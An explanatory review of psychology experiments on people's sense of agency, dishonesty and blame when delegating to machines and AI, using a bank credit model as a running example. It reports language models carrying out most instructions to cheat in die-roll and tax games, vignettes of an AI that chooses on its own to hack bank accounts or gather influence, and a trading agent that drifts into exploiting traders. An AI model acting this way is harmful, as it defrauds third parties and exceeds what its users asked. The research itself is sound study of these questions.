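Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a machine might weaken the sense of agency. In the best-known account, the brain predicts what we will see, hear and feel as a result of our actions, and compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, we feel in control. A machine that alters or delays our commands makes a mismatch more likely.

Unpredictability interferes with this process because people cannot reliably predict what an erratic machine will do. Opacity matters less, because people can learn to predict a machine without understanding it. Most drivers, for example, know little about engines but still feel that they control their cars.

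People's sense of control also depends on whether the outcome matches their goal, which can matter more than the details of the movement. A machine that helps people reach a goal may therefore make them feel more in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a game in which participants steered a dot with controls that responded late. They felt more in control when a computer secretly ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command.

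Automation seems to increase people's sense of agency only up to a point. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, cite research by Ueda and colleagues in which low to medium levels of automation raised people's sense of agency. Once automation passed 90%, performance kept improving but the sense of agency fell, apparently because people could no longer give themselves credit for the results.

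Another explanation is that people lose their choice when a system selects the action. People have a stronger sense of agency when they choose among several actions than when only one is available, and a weaker one when somebody orders them to act. People who give orders also have a weaker sense of agency than when they act themselves, which may be relevant to managers who leave decisions to a model.

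An officer who sees only the word "refuse" can still sign or override, but she has little basis for doing either. Opacity can weaken her choice in this way, and unpredictability has a similar effect if she can't tell what will happen after she chooses.

A third explanation is that people have to think about what the other agent might do. Beyer and colleagues had participants stop a ball before it rolled off the end of a slope. Participants reported less control when they believed a partner in the next room could also stop it. The researchers suggested that wondering what the partner would do made it harder to decide whether to act, and that this difficulty weakened participants' sense of control.

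If a partner were perfectly predictable, people would have nothing to wonder about. When people cannot see how a machine works, they may start guessing at its intentions, as they would with a person, and this could make them feel even less in control.

### A robot, a pump and Bobby

Ciardo and colleagues (2020) adapted the task for machines. A balloon on a screen grew towards a pin, and participants could stop it by tapping a cube. They reported less control when a robot shared the task than when they were alone, much as they did with a human partner. A mechanical pump did not have this effect. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) set out to extend this experiment in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*.

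If people reacted to the robot as they did because they took it for an agent, then mistaking a machine for an agent can weaken a person's sense of her own agency. An officer who thinks of the credit model as a colleague with a mind of its own might feel less in control than one who thinks of it as a calculator, even if both have the same override button. But a robot and a pump differ in many ways, so the comparison does not prove that people reacted to the robot because they saw it as an agent.

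Le and colleagues used an on-screen partner instead of a physical robot. In their first experiment, 123 people, after exclusions, played an online game in which a circle grew until somebody stopped it. Players always lost points, but they lost fewer the longer they waited, unless the circle turned red, in which case they lost the maximum. In one block of trials they played alone. In another they played with Bobby, a smiling face that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that stopped the circle on 30% of trials, and only after it had passed 80% of its full size. In a third block, players just watched the circle stop by itself.

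When the circle stopped, players heard a tone, and after a short delay the circle changed colour. They held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay lasted, then rated their control over the outcome. The researchers excluded trials in which someone playing alone or with Bobby did not act, so the comparison covers only circles that the players stopped themselves.

Players rated their sense of control at an average of 69 out of 100 when they played alone and 63 when they played with Bobby. Playing with Bobby lowered their ratings even though they could press the same key in both blocks. They still gave an average rating of 32 when they were only watching and had no control. They may have had an illusion of control or been reluctant to use the bottom of the scale.

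Binding changed in the opposite direction. On average, players reproduced 98% of the real delay when alone and only 91% with Bobby, so binding was stronger with a partner. (When they were watching, they overestimated the delay by 10%.)

The second experiment, with 102 people, added a block in which Bobby watched but could not act. Ratings of control averaged 72 when people acted alone, 70 when Bobby watched and 62 when Bobby could intervene. Bobby's presence alone made no significant difference, but people felt significantly less in control when Bobby might act first.

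Le and colleagues draw the same conclusion about binding, but their evidence is weak. Players reproduced 89% of the delay when alone, 87% when Bobby watched and 84% when Bobby could act. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that Bobby's ability to act strengthened binding. Even the difference between playing alone and playing with an active Bobby was modest. The combined data from both experiments were only about three times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none.

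Le and colleagues explain the opposite results by combining two of the mechanisms. They propose that thinking about what Bobby might do lowered people's ratings. But a player with Bobby could have left the circle to him, so pressing the key was more of a choice than it was for someone playing alone, and this strengthened binding. The explanation is plausible, but they had made no prediction about binding beforehand, so it still needs a separate test.

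They also measured how readily each person attributes human qualities to machines and other non-human things. In the first experiment, this tendency was not detectably related to either measure of agency. This result is some evidence against the idea that Bobby affected people because they took him for an agent, although someone who never attributes intentions to a car might still attribute them to a smiling partner with a name.

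In an older experiment by Obhi and Hall, described in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, participants tapped a pad to produce a tone. They believed that a partner behind a curtain could also produce it, but the tone always came from their own tap. When the partner was a computer, binding disappeared, even on trials in which participants were convinced they had caused the tone. If binding measures the sense of agency, a computer partner eliminated it in this experiment but strengthened it in another.

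### What binding measures

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested this with a machine that left people very little control. Students held a motorised arm and used it to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons, which produced a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. In one condition, they moved the cursor alone. In another, they shared it with a second student, and it stayed halfway between their two positions while each felt the other's pull. In the third, the partner was a computer that picked a button at random and dragged the cursor, along with the student's hand, towards it.

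At the end, 46 students rated their sense of agency from −3 to +3. The average was 2.6 when they acted alone, 0.2 with another student and −2.2 with the computer. In the 41 students whose time estimates the researchers could use, the type of partner had no significant overall effect on those estimates. Averaged over the three delays, they were about 495 milliseconds alone and 488 with the computer. If binding followed the sense of agency, the estimates should have been much longer with the computer.

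Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the timing of events. The computer moved smoothly and regularly, so students could predict when the button would go down even though they had little control over it.

They may be right, but when the students acted alone, their average estimate almost exactly matched the average real delay of 500 milliseconds. Before each block, the students had practised with delays and then learned the true lengths from the computer, which may have removed much of the binding. The experiment also had no condition in which students only watched, so it cannot show how much binding there was to begin with.

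With a computer partner, students estimated the shortest delay, 300 milliseconds, at 341 milliseconds and the longest, 700 milliseconds, at 632. When acting alone, they estimated 314 and 682. With the computer, they seem to have become less sure of the time and guessed closer to the middle. An experimenter who tested only the 700-millisecond delay could have concluded that the computer strengthened binding, and one who tested only the 300-millisecond delay could have concluded the opposite.

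Other experiments have produced binding when participants did nothing. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues had people watch a virtual-reality copy of their own arm press a button, which was followed by a tone. The press and the tone seemed closer together, much as they do when people press the button themselves. In other studies, binding was stronger when one event was more likely to have caused the other, whether or not anyone had intended it. These results suggest that people perceive a cause and its effect as close together in time, including when the cause is not their own action.

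Defenders of the measure reply that intention might still contribute to binding. Le and colleagues accept that binding can occur without intention, but argue that researchers can isolate the part that comes from acting by comparing it with a well-matched condition in which the participant only watches. Some findings also link binding to felt agency. When Woolford and Suzuki's students shared the cursor with one another, those who felt they were pressing the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own estimates when alone, than those who did not. The students who felt this intention also tended to lead the movement.

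But leading a movement also makes its timing easier to predict, so this finding does not separate the feeling of agency from prediction. For now, strong binding is poor evidence that an operator feels in control. A bank could probably produce strong binding by making the screen flash green at a fixed interval after the officer clicked "confirm", even if a second department made all the decisions.

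### Reliability and explanations

People who feel less in control when working with a machine might feel more in control with a better one. Vantrepotte and colleagues asked participants to work out which way a cloud of dots was moving and press an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials participants chose the arrow, and on others they had to press the one an assistance system had chosen. The study used three levels of reliability for the system. The least reliable system did worse than the participants, the middle one did about as well, and the best one did better. On half the trials, the system displayed its confidence in each direction.

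Binding was strongest with the least reliable system. The 34 participants in the analysis underestimated the delay between their keypress and a sound by 159 milliseconds with that system and by 127 with the most reliable one. This difference depended on whether participants could see the system's confidence. When they could, they underestimated the delay by 184 and 121 milliseconds, respectively. When they could not, reliability made no significant difference.

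Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more effort into a task when they cannot rely on the machine, and that a confidence score helps them judge how much effort they need. This makes sense, but it suggests that binding tracked effort rather than how much control people felt. When the system did not show its confidence, binding was also stronger when the system imposed the choice than when participants chose freely, which is hard to reconcile with felt control.

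The researchers did not ask participants to rate their sense of control, because they feared that doing so would influence ratings of the system's acceptability. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people felt more in control with the worst system. Participants did not prefer that system, and rated its usefulness at 45, compared with 67 for the best one. An employer who chose a system to maximize binding would get the one that made more mistakes and that staff liked less.

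According to the paper's summary, the more explicable system also gave people a stronger sense of agency, but the analysis showed no overall effect of the confidence display on binding. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that give clearer support. In one, showing the system's confidence partly restored people's sense of agency. In the other, by Le Goff and colleagues, a system that announced what it was about to do improved the sense of agency and performance.

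A confidence score helps an operator predict when the system may be wrong, but not understand why, so it reduces unpredictability more than opacity. Announcing the system's next action has much the same effect. A confidence score is therefore not an explanation in the sense Baum and colleagues had in mind for the hiring manager.

*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, tested the effect of explanations in simulated automated driving. Participants reported less control when AI assisted them than when they drove manually. Explanations partly restored it, especially when they combined a "proximal" reason for the immediate action (for example, the car is braking because a van has pulled out) with a "distal" reason based on the longer-term goal (such as arriving safely). Explanations helped less when participants had stated what they wanted to do and the outcome was different.

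That exception is reassuring because it suggests that a good explanation does not entirely hide a loss of control. But an explanation does not give people more power over the car, so if it makes them feel more in control, it encourages a false sense of agency.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* acknowledges that illusions of control are common when people work with machines, but adds that they can be useful, because an operator who feels in control may stay engaged and notice a failure sooner. This could justify a mild illusion for a safety driver who can take over, but not for the loan officer whose overrides another department reverses.

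### Control and blame

Most of these experiments used circles, dots and tones, which gave participants no reason to feel guilty. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) used a more serious task. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to bystanders. They worked without support in one block, with an aggressive AI in another and with a conservative AI in a third. Only some of the trials were morally difficult.

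The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI supported them. Their sense of agency, measured implicitly, was higher in the morally difficult trials.

Cadets reported less responsibility when they had an AI than when they had none, while their implicit agency was higher in difficult trials than in easy ones. Because these are different comparisons, they don't show the AI lowering one measure and raising the other, as in Bobby's pattern. A hard moral decision probably also takes more effort, and effort may be what strengthened binding in the experiment with the dots.

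The fall in reported responsibility matters more for blame, and it occurred with both AIs. A cadet who kills a bystander after following aggressive advice might blame the AI, but it is less obvious why conservative advice should also make cadets feel less responsible. Perhaps people feel they share the decision with any adviser, whatever the advice. If the advice changed what the cadets did, they were also partly right to feel less responsible.

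Even so, reporting less responsibility in a simulation is different from refusing blame for a death. Berberian and colleagues asked people whether they had caused a manoeuvre, and Le and colleagues asked how much control they had over a circle. Someone can answer "very little" to both questions and still accept blame, as Williams's lorry driver might. In some other experiments, people accept more blame when they work with an AI, so researchers cannot infer how much people blame themselves from how much control they report.

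An experiment on how people's sense of agency relates to their sense of responsibility would have to measure both after a decision that harmed someone. Loan officers could review real people's applications for small sums, with or without a model's recommendation. Some officers' overrides would take effect, while the experimenters would ignore those of others. After learning that they had wrongly refused someone, the officers would rate how much in control they had felt and how much they were to blame, and could give up part of their own pay to compensate the applicant. If officers who felt less in control also gave less, even when their overrides had taken effect, then a weaker sense of agency would be a reason to worry about whether people take responsibility for what they do with machines.

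## Whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them

The cadets who felt less responsible with an AI may still have decided as carefully as they would have alone, so how people feel about a decision and how they behave need separate evidence. In one survey about self-driving cars, reported by MIT Sloan Management Review, respondents' sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to retake control in an emergency. Other experiments have measured what people do, and in several of them people cheated more when a machine acted for them. There is much less evidence that they cheated because they felt less responsible.

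### Ten rolls of a die

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every spot they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a simple program to do it for them, in one of three ways:

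| What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and they were honest at almost the same rates.

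The 15% figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted every dial position except "maximize accuracy" as cheating, so people who set the dial at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. But participants probably weren't choosing at random. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) used a dial with the same labels, and 31% of people chose maximum profit while 11% chose maximum accuracy. Köbis and colleagues also reached the same main conclusions when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

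### Cheating without asking for it

Most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, which limits how much they cheat. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" means spelling out the lie, but a person can turn the dial to "maximize profit" without mentioning a false number. The program then sets a target of 60 and raises the reported rolls until they reach it. The person collects an extra 25 cents and can still think of the instruction as a request for profit.

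The same thing can happen in a business. The bank's managers might ask the vendor for the most profitable model and get one that makes money by refusing good applicants from one ethnic group, even though nobody asked for discrimination. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that companies had set to maximise profit. The algorithms prompted drivers to relocate, which created artificial price surges.

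Vagueness cannot explain the whole effect, though. Honesty fell from 95% to about 75% even when people had to write explicit rules, a result Köbis and colleagues had not expected. This may be because writing a rule takes only one decision, whereas people who report for themselves have to lie again at every roll.

The effect may not be specific to machines. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the chatbot for significantly more of it. In a later game about declaring income for tax, people did want machines to cheat slightly more than human delegates, declaring 83% of the income rather than 85%.

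The delegates differed far more. Human delegates carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll task. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result shows how delegating to machines could increase dishonesty even if people's intentions stayed the same. A manager who wants something improper done may have to look for a willing employee, because some will refuse.

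### Who involved ChatGPT

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, tested more directly whether people use a machine to get rid of responsibility. They gave each participant $10 to divide with a recipient, who had no say. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer.

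Participants who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less. Tontrup and Sprigman ran an otherwise identical version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT to test whether the AI's apparent capacity for responsibility mattered. They conclude that many people regard an AI as able to take on moral responsibility, and that delegating the transfer to it made people less uncomfortable about being selfish.

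People chose for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have been different to begin with. Simple selfishness is unlikely to explain their smaller transfers, because generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish people were. Tontrup and Sprigman think generous people did so more often because keeping the money would otherwise have troubled them more. Only assigning ChatGPT at random could rule out other differences.

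Participants who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. They may have involved it because they thought it could share the responsibility, or they may have wanted to keep more money and persuaded themselves that the AI was responsible.

### Not knowing, not asking and blaming the machine

Suppose a manager at the bank sets the credit model to maximise profit, and it starts to discriminate. He may not have known that it would discriminate, he may have suspected it and avoided finding out, or he may have known and thought that the model would be to blame.

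Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people ask for cheating because they are honestly unsure what the program will do. Half of the 788 participants could preview exactly what the program would report at each position of the dial. This group explored the dial much more than the others did and predicted the program's reports more accurately, so they had understood the preview. They still asked for as much cheating as the participants who had no preview.

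The share of people who chose complete honesty rose from 11% with the neutral labels to 30% when the dial ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating". This suggests that people could cheat without being unsure about the program, as long as the labels did not call it cheating.

Some participants who did not see the word "cheating" may have sincerely thought the paid game allowed them to maximise profit, rather than looking for an excuse. They rated the high settings as more permissible than participants who saw the word did, and they felt more honest. Even with the explicit label, 20% chose to cheat as much as possible.

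Ignorance is chosen only when people avoid information they could easily have had. *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes an experiment that did not involve AI. When participants knew how their choice would affect a partner, 55% shared money equally. When they could decide whether to find out, 40% chose not to, and the share who chose altruistically fell to 39%.

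*Preference for Explainable AI* found something similar among people acting as loan officers, who used an AI's predictions of default to help decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

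According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the bonuses made almost no difference to how often people avoided explanations once arbitrary details had replaced the demographic ones, so people were not just avoiding extra reading. But failing to ask for an explanation does not prove a guilty motive. In a second experiment, where fairness was not at issue, participants undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions.

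The two studies gave people different kinds of information, so their results don't necessarily conflict on whether information makes people behave better. The preview of the die-roll program showed people how much they would gain, while the explanation of the credit model showed them whom they would wrong. Showing people whom they would wrong is closer to putting the word "cheating" on the dial.

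The ChatGPT experiment is the best evidence that people blame the machine, but it cannot show whether they believed the machine was responsible before they wanted an excuse. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) gives some reason to suspect that the wish for an excuse came first. Participants could choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven children, or they could hand the choice over. In the larger of the two experiments, 28% handed it over when the option was an AI, compared with 18% when the option was another person.

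People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI. People who could delegate to an AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (an average of 2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Hüholt and Szech think people talked themselves into trusting the AI because they didn't want to make a real decision themselves. The difference in ratings is small, but the researchers assigned people to the real and hypothetical choices at random, so prior opinions of AI are unlikely to explain it.

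None of this shows that delegating made anyone behave badly. Participants gained no money from either donation. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI on the choices of people who decided for themselves, so the children may have fared about as well whether or not participants delegated.

The evidence is mixed on whether other people accept a machine's involvement as an excuse. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people escape guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that punishment did not depend on whether selfish advice came from an AI or a human.

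### An agent that feels like oneself

These explanations assume that people distance themselves from what a machine does. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* proposes that a highly personalised agent could instead lead people to see its actions as their own. In its example, an investor's trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent's trades feel like her own, and she never overrides one. Under competitive pressure, the agent begins to exploit less-informed traders. She can see these trades, but they look to her like her own strategy working well.

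On this hypothesis, she feels fully responsible for the trades but does not examine them. The paper compares her to a driver who feels in complete control of the car but does not consider the ethics of every lane change. It accepts that she would probably still notice a vivid or obvious harm.

The hypothesis has only indirect support. The paper reports no experiment of its own and relies on findings that people feel more agency when an action is easy to choose or when automation follows their intentions. It acknowledges that experiments on delegation have not systematically varied how personalised the machine is. The programs in the die-roll task had no information about the people who used them.

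The paper makes a prediction that could distinguish the two views. If people keep a harmful agent running because they feel distant from it, they should say that its actions are not really theirs. If the paper's hypothesis is right, users of personalised agents should claim the agents' actions as their own and be slower to override them than users of generic agents are.

The answer affects what an employer should do. Encouraging people to feel more responsible, as Khomkhunsorn recommends, would do little for the investor, who already regards the trades as hers. Having another person review them would help her more. She may also be under a delusion of agency, since she believes she is directing a strategy that the agent has changed without her.

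### Results that point the other way

Some experiments have found that delegating had no effect on behaviour or improved it. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people decide how to divide money together with either another person or a machine. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt, and had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on their choices. Nobody in that comparison decided alone, so it does not show that a machine has no effect.

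More recent results are harder to reconcile with the ChatGPT experiment. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) summarises the first findings that Terrucha and Köbis presented that year from a project designed for 3,200 people. People were more generous when they instructed an AI to divide money for them than when they divided it themselves. In three other games, where the result also depended on another player's actions, delegating made people less cooperative.

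People may have cooperated less to protect themselves, because they expected the other side to be uncooperative. Someone dividing money with a powerless recipient has no such worry, so that task is a better test of whether delegating makes people more selfish, and there it made them less selfish. This is hard to explain by supposing that people are more principled when they have to state in advance how an agent should act, because writing rules in advance made people less honest in the die-roll task.

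People who delegate with good intentions can also fail. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, groups had to contribute enough money to reach a shared target. When the options were limited, people who used programmed agents contributed more than people who did not, but they were no more successful. Some groups narrowly missed the target because their agents had programming errors that nobody could correct during the game.

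### From cents to loans

In the die-roll task, nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating, and the only victims were the researchers. Cheating on the task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. But the studies that found this looked at people acting for themselves, and they do not show that someone who misuses a dial would misuse a credit model.

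A bank manager has more to gain and more to lose than the participants did, and the model's settings leave a record that an auditor can find. These differences might make him more careful. But asking for profit is a normal part of his job, so he might be even less likely than the participants to see anything wrong with it.

The loan experiment is the closest to professional work because the loans were real and the explanations concerned discrimination. But its participants were recruited online, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. They did not have a banker's training, career or legal duties, so their behaviour cannot show how often professional loan officers would avoid an explanation.

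Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but found no clear pattern. In the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, guilt was low at every dial setting. People changed how much they cheated without any measurable change in guilt, so it is risky for an employer to rely on how responsible its staff say they feel.

The bank could change the instructions instead. When managers choose a target for the model, the screen could show how many creditworthy applicants from each ethnic group the model would refuse at each setting, and label those refusals as wrongful. Managers with profit-related bonuses might prefer not to look, so the bank should not make the figures optional.

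## How people divide blame among user, machine and developer

If the bank's managers see how many good applicants a setting would wrongly refuse and choose it anyway, most people would probably blame the managers. It is harder to predict whom people will blame when a person and a machine worked together and either could have made the mistake. In some experiments participants hold the person more responsible, and in others the machine. The experiments asked different questions, which explains much of the disagreement.

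### A lending error with two suspects

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) opens with the loan case and reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a similar error. In the story, a two-member team assessed loan applications at a bank, and an audit found the team responsible for a mistake. Some participants read about a person working with an AI system, and others read about two people. The story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake.

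Participants then divided the responsibility by moving a slider between the two members of the team. A score of 100 put all of it on the person in question, 0 put all of it on the teammate, and 50 split it equally.

In Study 1, participants imagined being on the team themselves. They learned that the bank had set customers' borrowing limits according to their backgrounds instead of their ability to repay. On average, they gave themselves 47.81 points when their teammate was an AI and 40.81 when it was a colleague. The other three studies found larger differences:

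| Study | Error | Person judged | Score with an AI | Score with another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | An employee | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Loans that clients could not afford | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Discrimination | An employee called Jo | 64 | 55 |

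In Study 1, people assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI. They took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague mainly because they had given the colleague 59 points, although they had no reason to think him more at fault than themselves. So working with the AI seems to have made people less inclined to excuse themselves, without making them take more than an equal share. In Studies 3 and 4, however, they took more than half.

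People also disagreed a great deal, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, the scores of people with an AI teammate had a standard deviation of 33 points, compared with 24 for people with a human colleague. Scores spread evenly along the whole slider would have had a standard deviation of only 29, so many people with an AI teammate must have put most of the responsibility either on themselves or on the AI.

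Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect is strong enough to counteract people's tendency to excuse themselves. But that tendency was still present in Study 4, where people with an AI teammate gave themselves 56 points, while people judging Jo in the same position gave Jo 64. Having an AI teammate raised both scores by about the same amount.

### Freedom to decide

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as less free to decide. In Study 2, the researchers asked participants which team member could have had more freedom, independence and say in how to do the work. The employee scored about 71 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 53 when the teammate was another employee.

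They then estimated how much of the difference in responsibility could be due to autonomy. Having an AI teammate raised the employee's autonomy score by 17.62 points, and each additional point was associated with about 0.3 more points of responsibility. That accounts for roughly 5.3 of the 12.15 points by which the AI raised the employee's responsibility, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained.

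Even the explained part is uncertain, because participants answered the questions about autonomy after assigning responsibility. Someone who had already blamed the employee might have credited him with more autonomy in order to justify the blame.

The researchers also tested two other explanations. One was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, and they own up to mistakes to restore it. But participants in Study 3 did not feel significantly more threatened by an AI than by a colleague, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The other was that people see less of a mind in an AI than in a colleague. Participants in Study 4 did, but this did not explain the effect. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes other research, which found that seeing an AI as human-like increases blame on the AI and reduces blame on the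 people involved. How much of a mind people see in an AI may therefore still affect blame in other situations.

Part of the effect may simply reflect which questions the studies asked. Study 1 asked only who was more responsible, while the later studies averaged the answers to three questions, including who should take most of the punishment. People may choose the human on that question because punishing software seems pointless, which would help explain why the effect was smallest in Study 1. The data are public, so someone could check this by analysing the three questions separately.

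The participants were also imagining an error that had no consequences for them, and someone whose job was at risk might be much less willing to accept responsibility. All four studies concerned bank loans. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them, meaning they did not publish their predictions and planned analysis beforehand. This matters most for Study 1, where the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.036). The other three studies found the same pattern much more clearly, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

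### Henry Brown and the bank

Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants read about Henry Brown, who uses a widely available AI system. The AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts, causing losses of millions of dollars. Participants rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses, deserved blame for them and could have foreseen them.

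In the first study, which had 50 participants, Henry asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Henry 45. In one version of the second study, Henry tells the AI to get the money by breaking into the accounts. Participants then gave Henry 86.7 and the AI 47.4, although the AI committed the same crime.

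This fits the idea that people assign more blame to whoever was freer to decide. But Henry's intentions changed along with the AI's freedom, since he meant to commit a crime only when he ordered one. The story also called him "a malicious user" when he ordered the hacking and just "a user" when he did not, and it said that the AI "took the initiative" when it chose the crime itself. Such wording, known as *agentive linguistic framing*, can itself affect whom people hold responsible (*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, 2025).

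Another version gave the AI even more freedom. Henry only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides to gather money to increase its own influence. Blame ratings were almost the same as when Henry had asked for money, at about 73 for the AI and 49 for Henry. If blame depended closely on the AI's freedom, Henry should have received less. Perhaps people care mainly about who chose to commit the crime, which was the AI both times. But 49 is still high for someone who only talked about his plans. Some participants may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

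In the third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. The table compares the ratings for blame with those from the second study:

| Who gave the instruction | Instruction | Who did the hacking | Henry's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | Hack the bank | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Henry | Make money | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | Hack the bank | Henry | 87 | 57 |
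| AI | Make money | Henry | 94 | 26 |

When the instruction was to hack the bank, people blamed Henry more than the AI, whether he gave the instruction or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they blamed whichever of them chose to hack, but they blamed Henry more for that choice than the AI for the same choice.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able than a person to depart from its instructions. This is plausible when the AI is instructed to hack a bank, but less convincing when it chose the crime itself, because participants were told that nobody had instructed it to. The two studies used separately recruited groups, and participants in the third study were about seven years older on average, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

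### Adding a developer

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry only asked for money, the developer had failed to test the AI's security properly, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI was running. The developer received 82 for blame, the AI 68 and Henry 36.

When the story included a developer, Henry's rating for causing the losses averaged 38.10, compared with 50.91 in the earlier study without one. The AI's rating did not fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans in it, but not how they judge the AI.

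The evidence for that contrast is weak. Henry's causal rating fell by about 13 points and the AI's by about 6, but the two falls did not differ significantly when compared directly. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, his causal rating was not significantly lower when the developer had released the AI despite knowing it could attack banks.

The fifth study gives another reason for doubt. It added no person, but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, his causal rating was 25, about half what it had been when the story described a single AI, and a larger fall than adding the developer had caused. People may give Henry less of the responsibility when there are more candidates for it, human or not.

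Carro and Lagnado also think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still blamed humans even when an AI chose the crime. But the developer in these stories was at fault, because it had either skipped proper tests or ignored their results. Matthias was concerned with harms that occur even when everyone has been careful. A better test would describe a developer who had tested the system thoroughly and a user who had supervised it, and ask whether people still wanted to blame someone, though this would show only whether people think there is a gap.

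### Everyday decisions and driving

Two other studies found people more willing to hold AI responsible. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about decisions that a person and an AI had made together, some with good results and some with bad. Some participants judged as the person involved and others as observers. Overall, they tended to assign more responsibility to the AI.

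Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied how 940 people judged a human driver and an assistance system. Participants held an AI assistant partly responsible even when it only advised the driver, but did not hold an instrument without AI responsible, as Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports. Their judgements did not differ significantly by whether the AI gave its advice in words or by touch. Yet they also strongly regarded the AI assistant as a tool.

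These views seem inconsistent. Part of the explanation may be that participants meant only causal responsibility, as when people say that a faulty brake was responsible for a crash. But an ordinary instrument can also contribute to a crash, so this cannot fully explain their answers. Participants may also have thought that the AI assistant exercised some judgement, though not enough to make it a moral agent.

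### Why the results differ

"More responsible" means different things in these studies. Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who had an AI teammate with people who had a human one, while Brailsford and colleagues compared the person with the AI. Both findings can be true, as in Nyilasy's Study 1, where people took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one but still gave the AI 52 of the 100 points.

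Dividing 100 points also differs from giving separate ratings. Suppose someone rates the loan officer's blame at 80 whoever her teammate is, and would rate a human teammate at 80 but an AI at 40. If he divides 100 points in proportion to these ratings, the officer gets 50 when her teammate is human and 67 when it is an AI, even though he blames her equally in both cases. All the differences that Nyilasy and colleagues found could have arisen because people blame an AI less than they would blame a human teammate.

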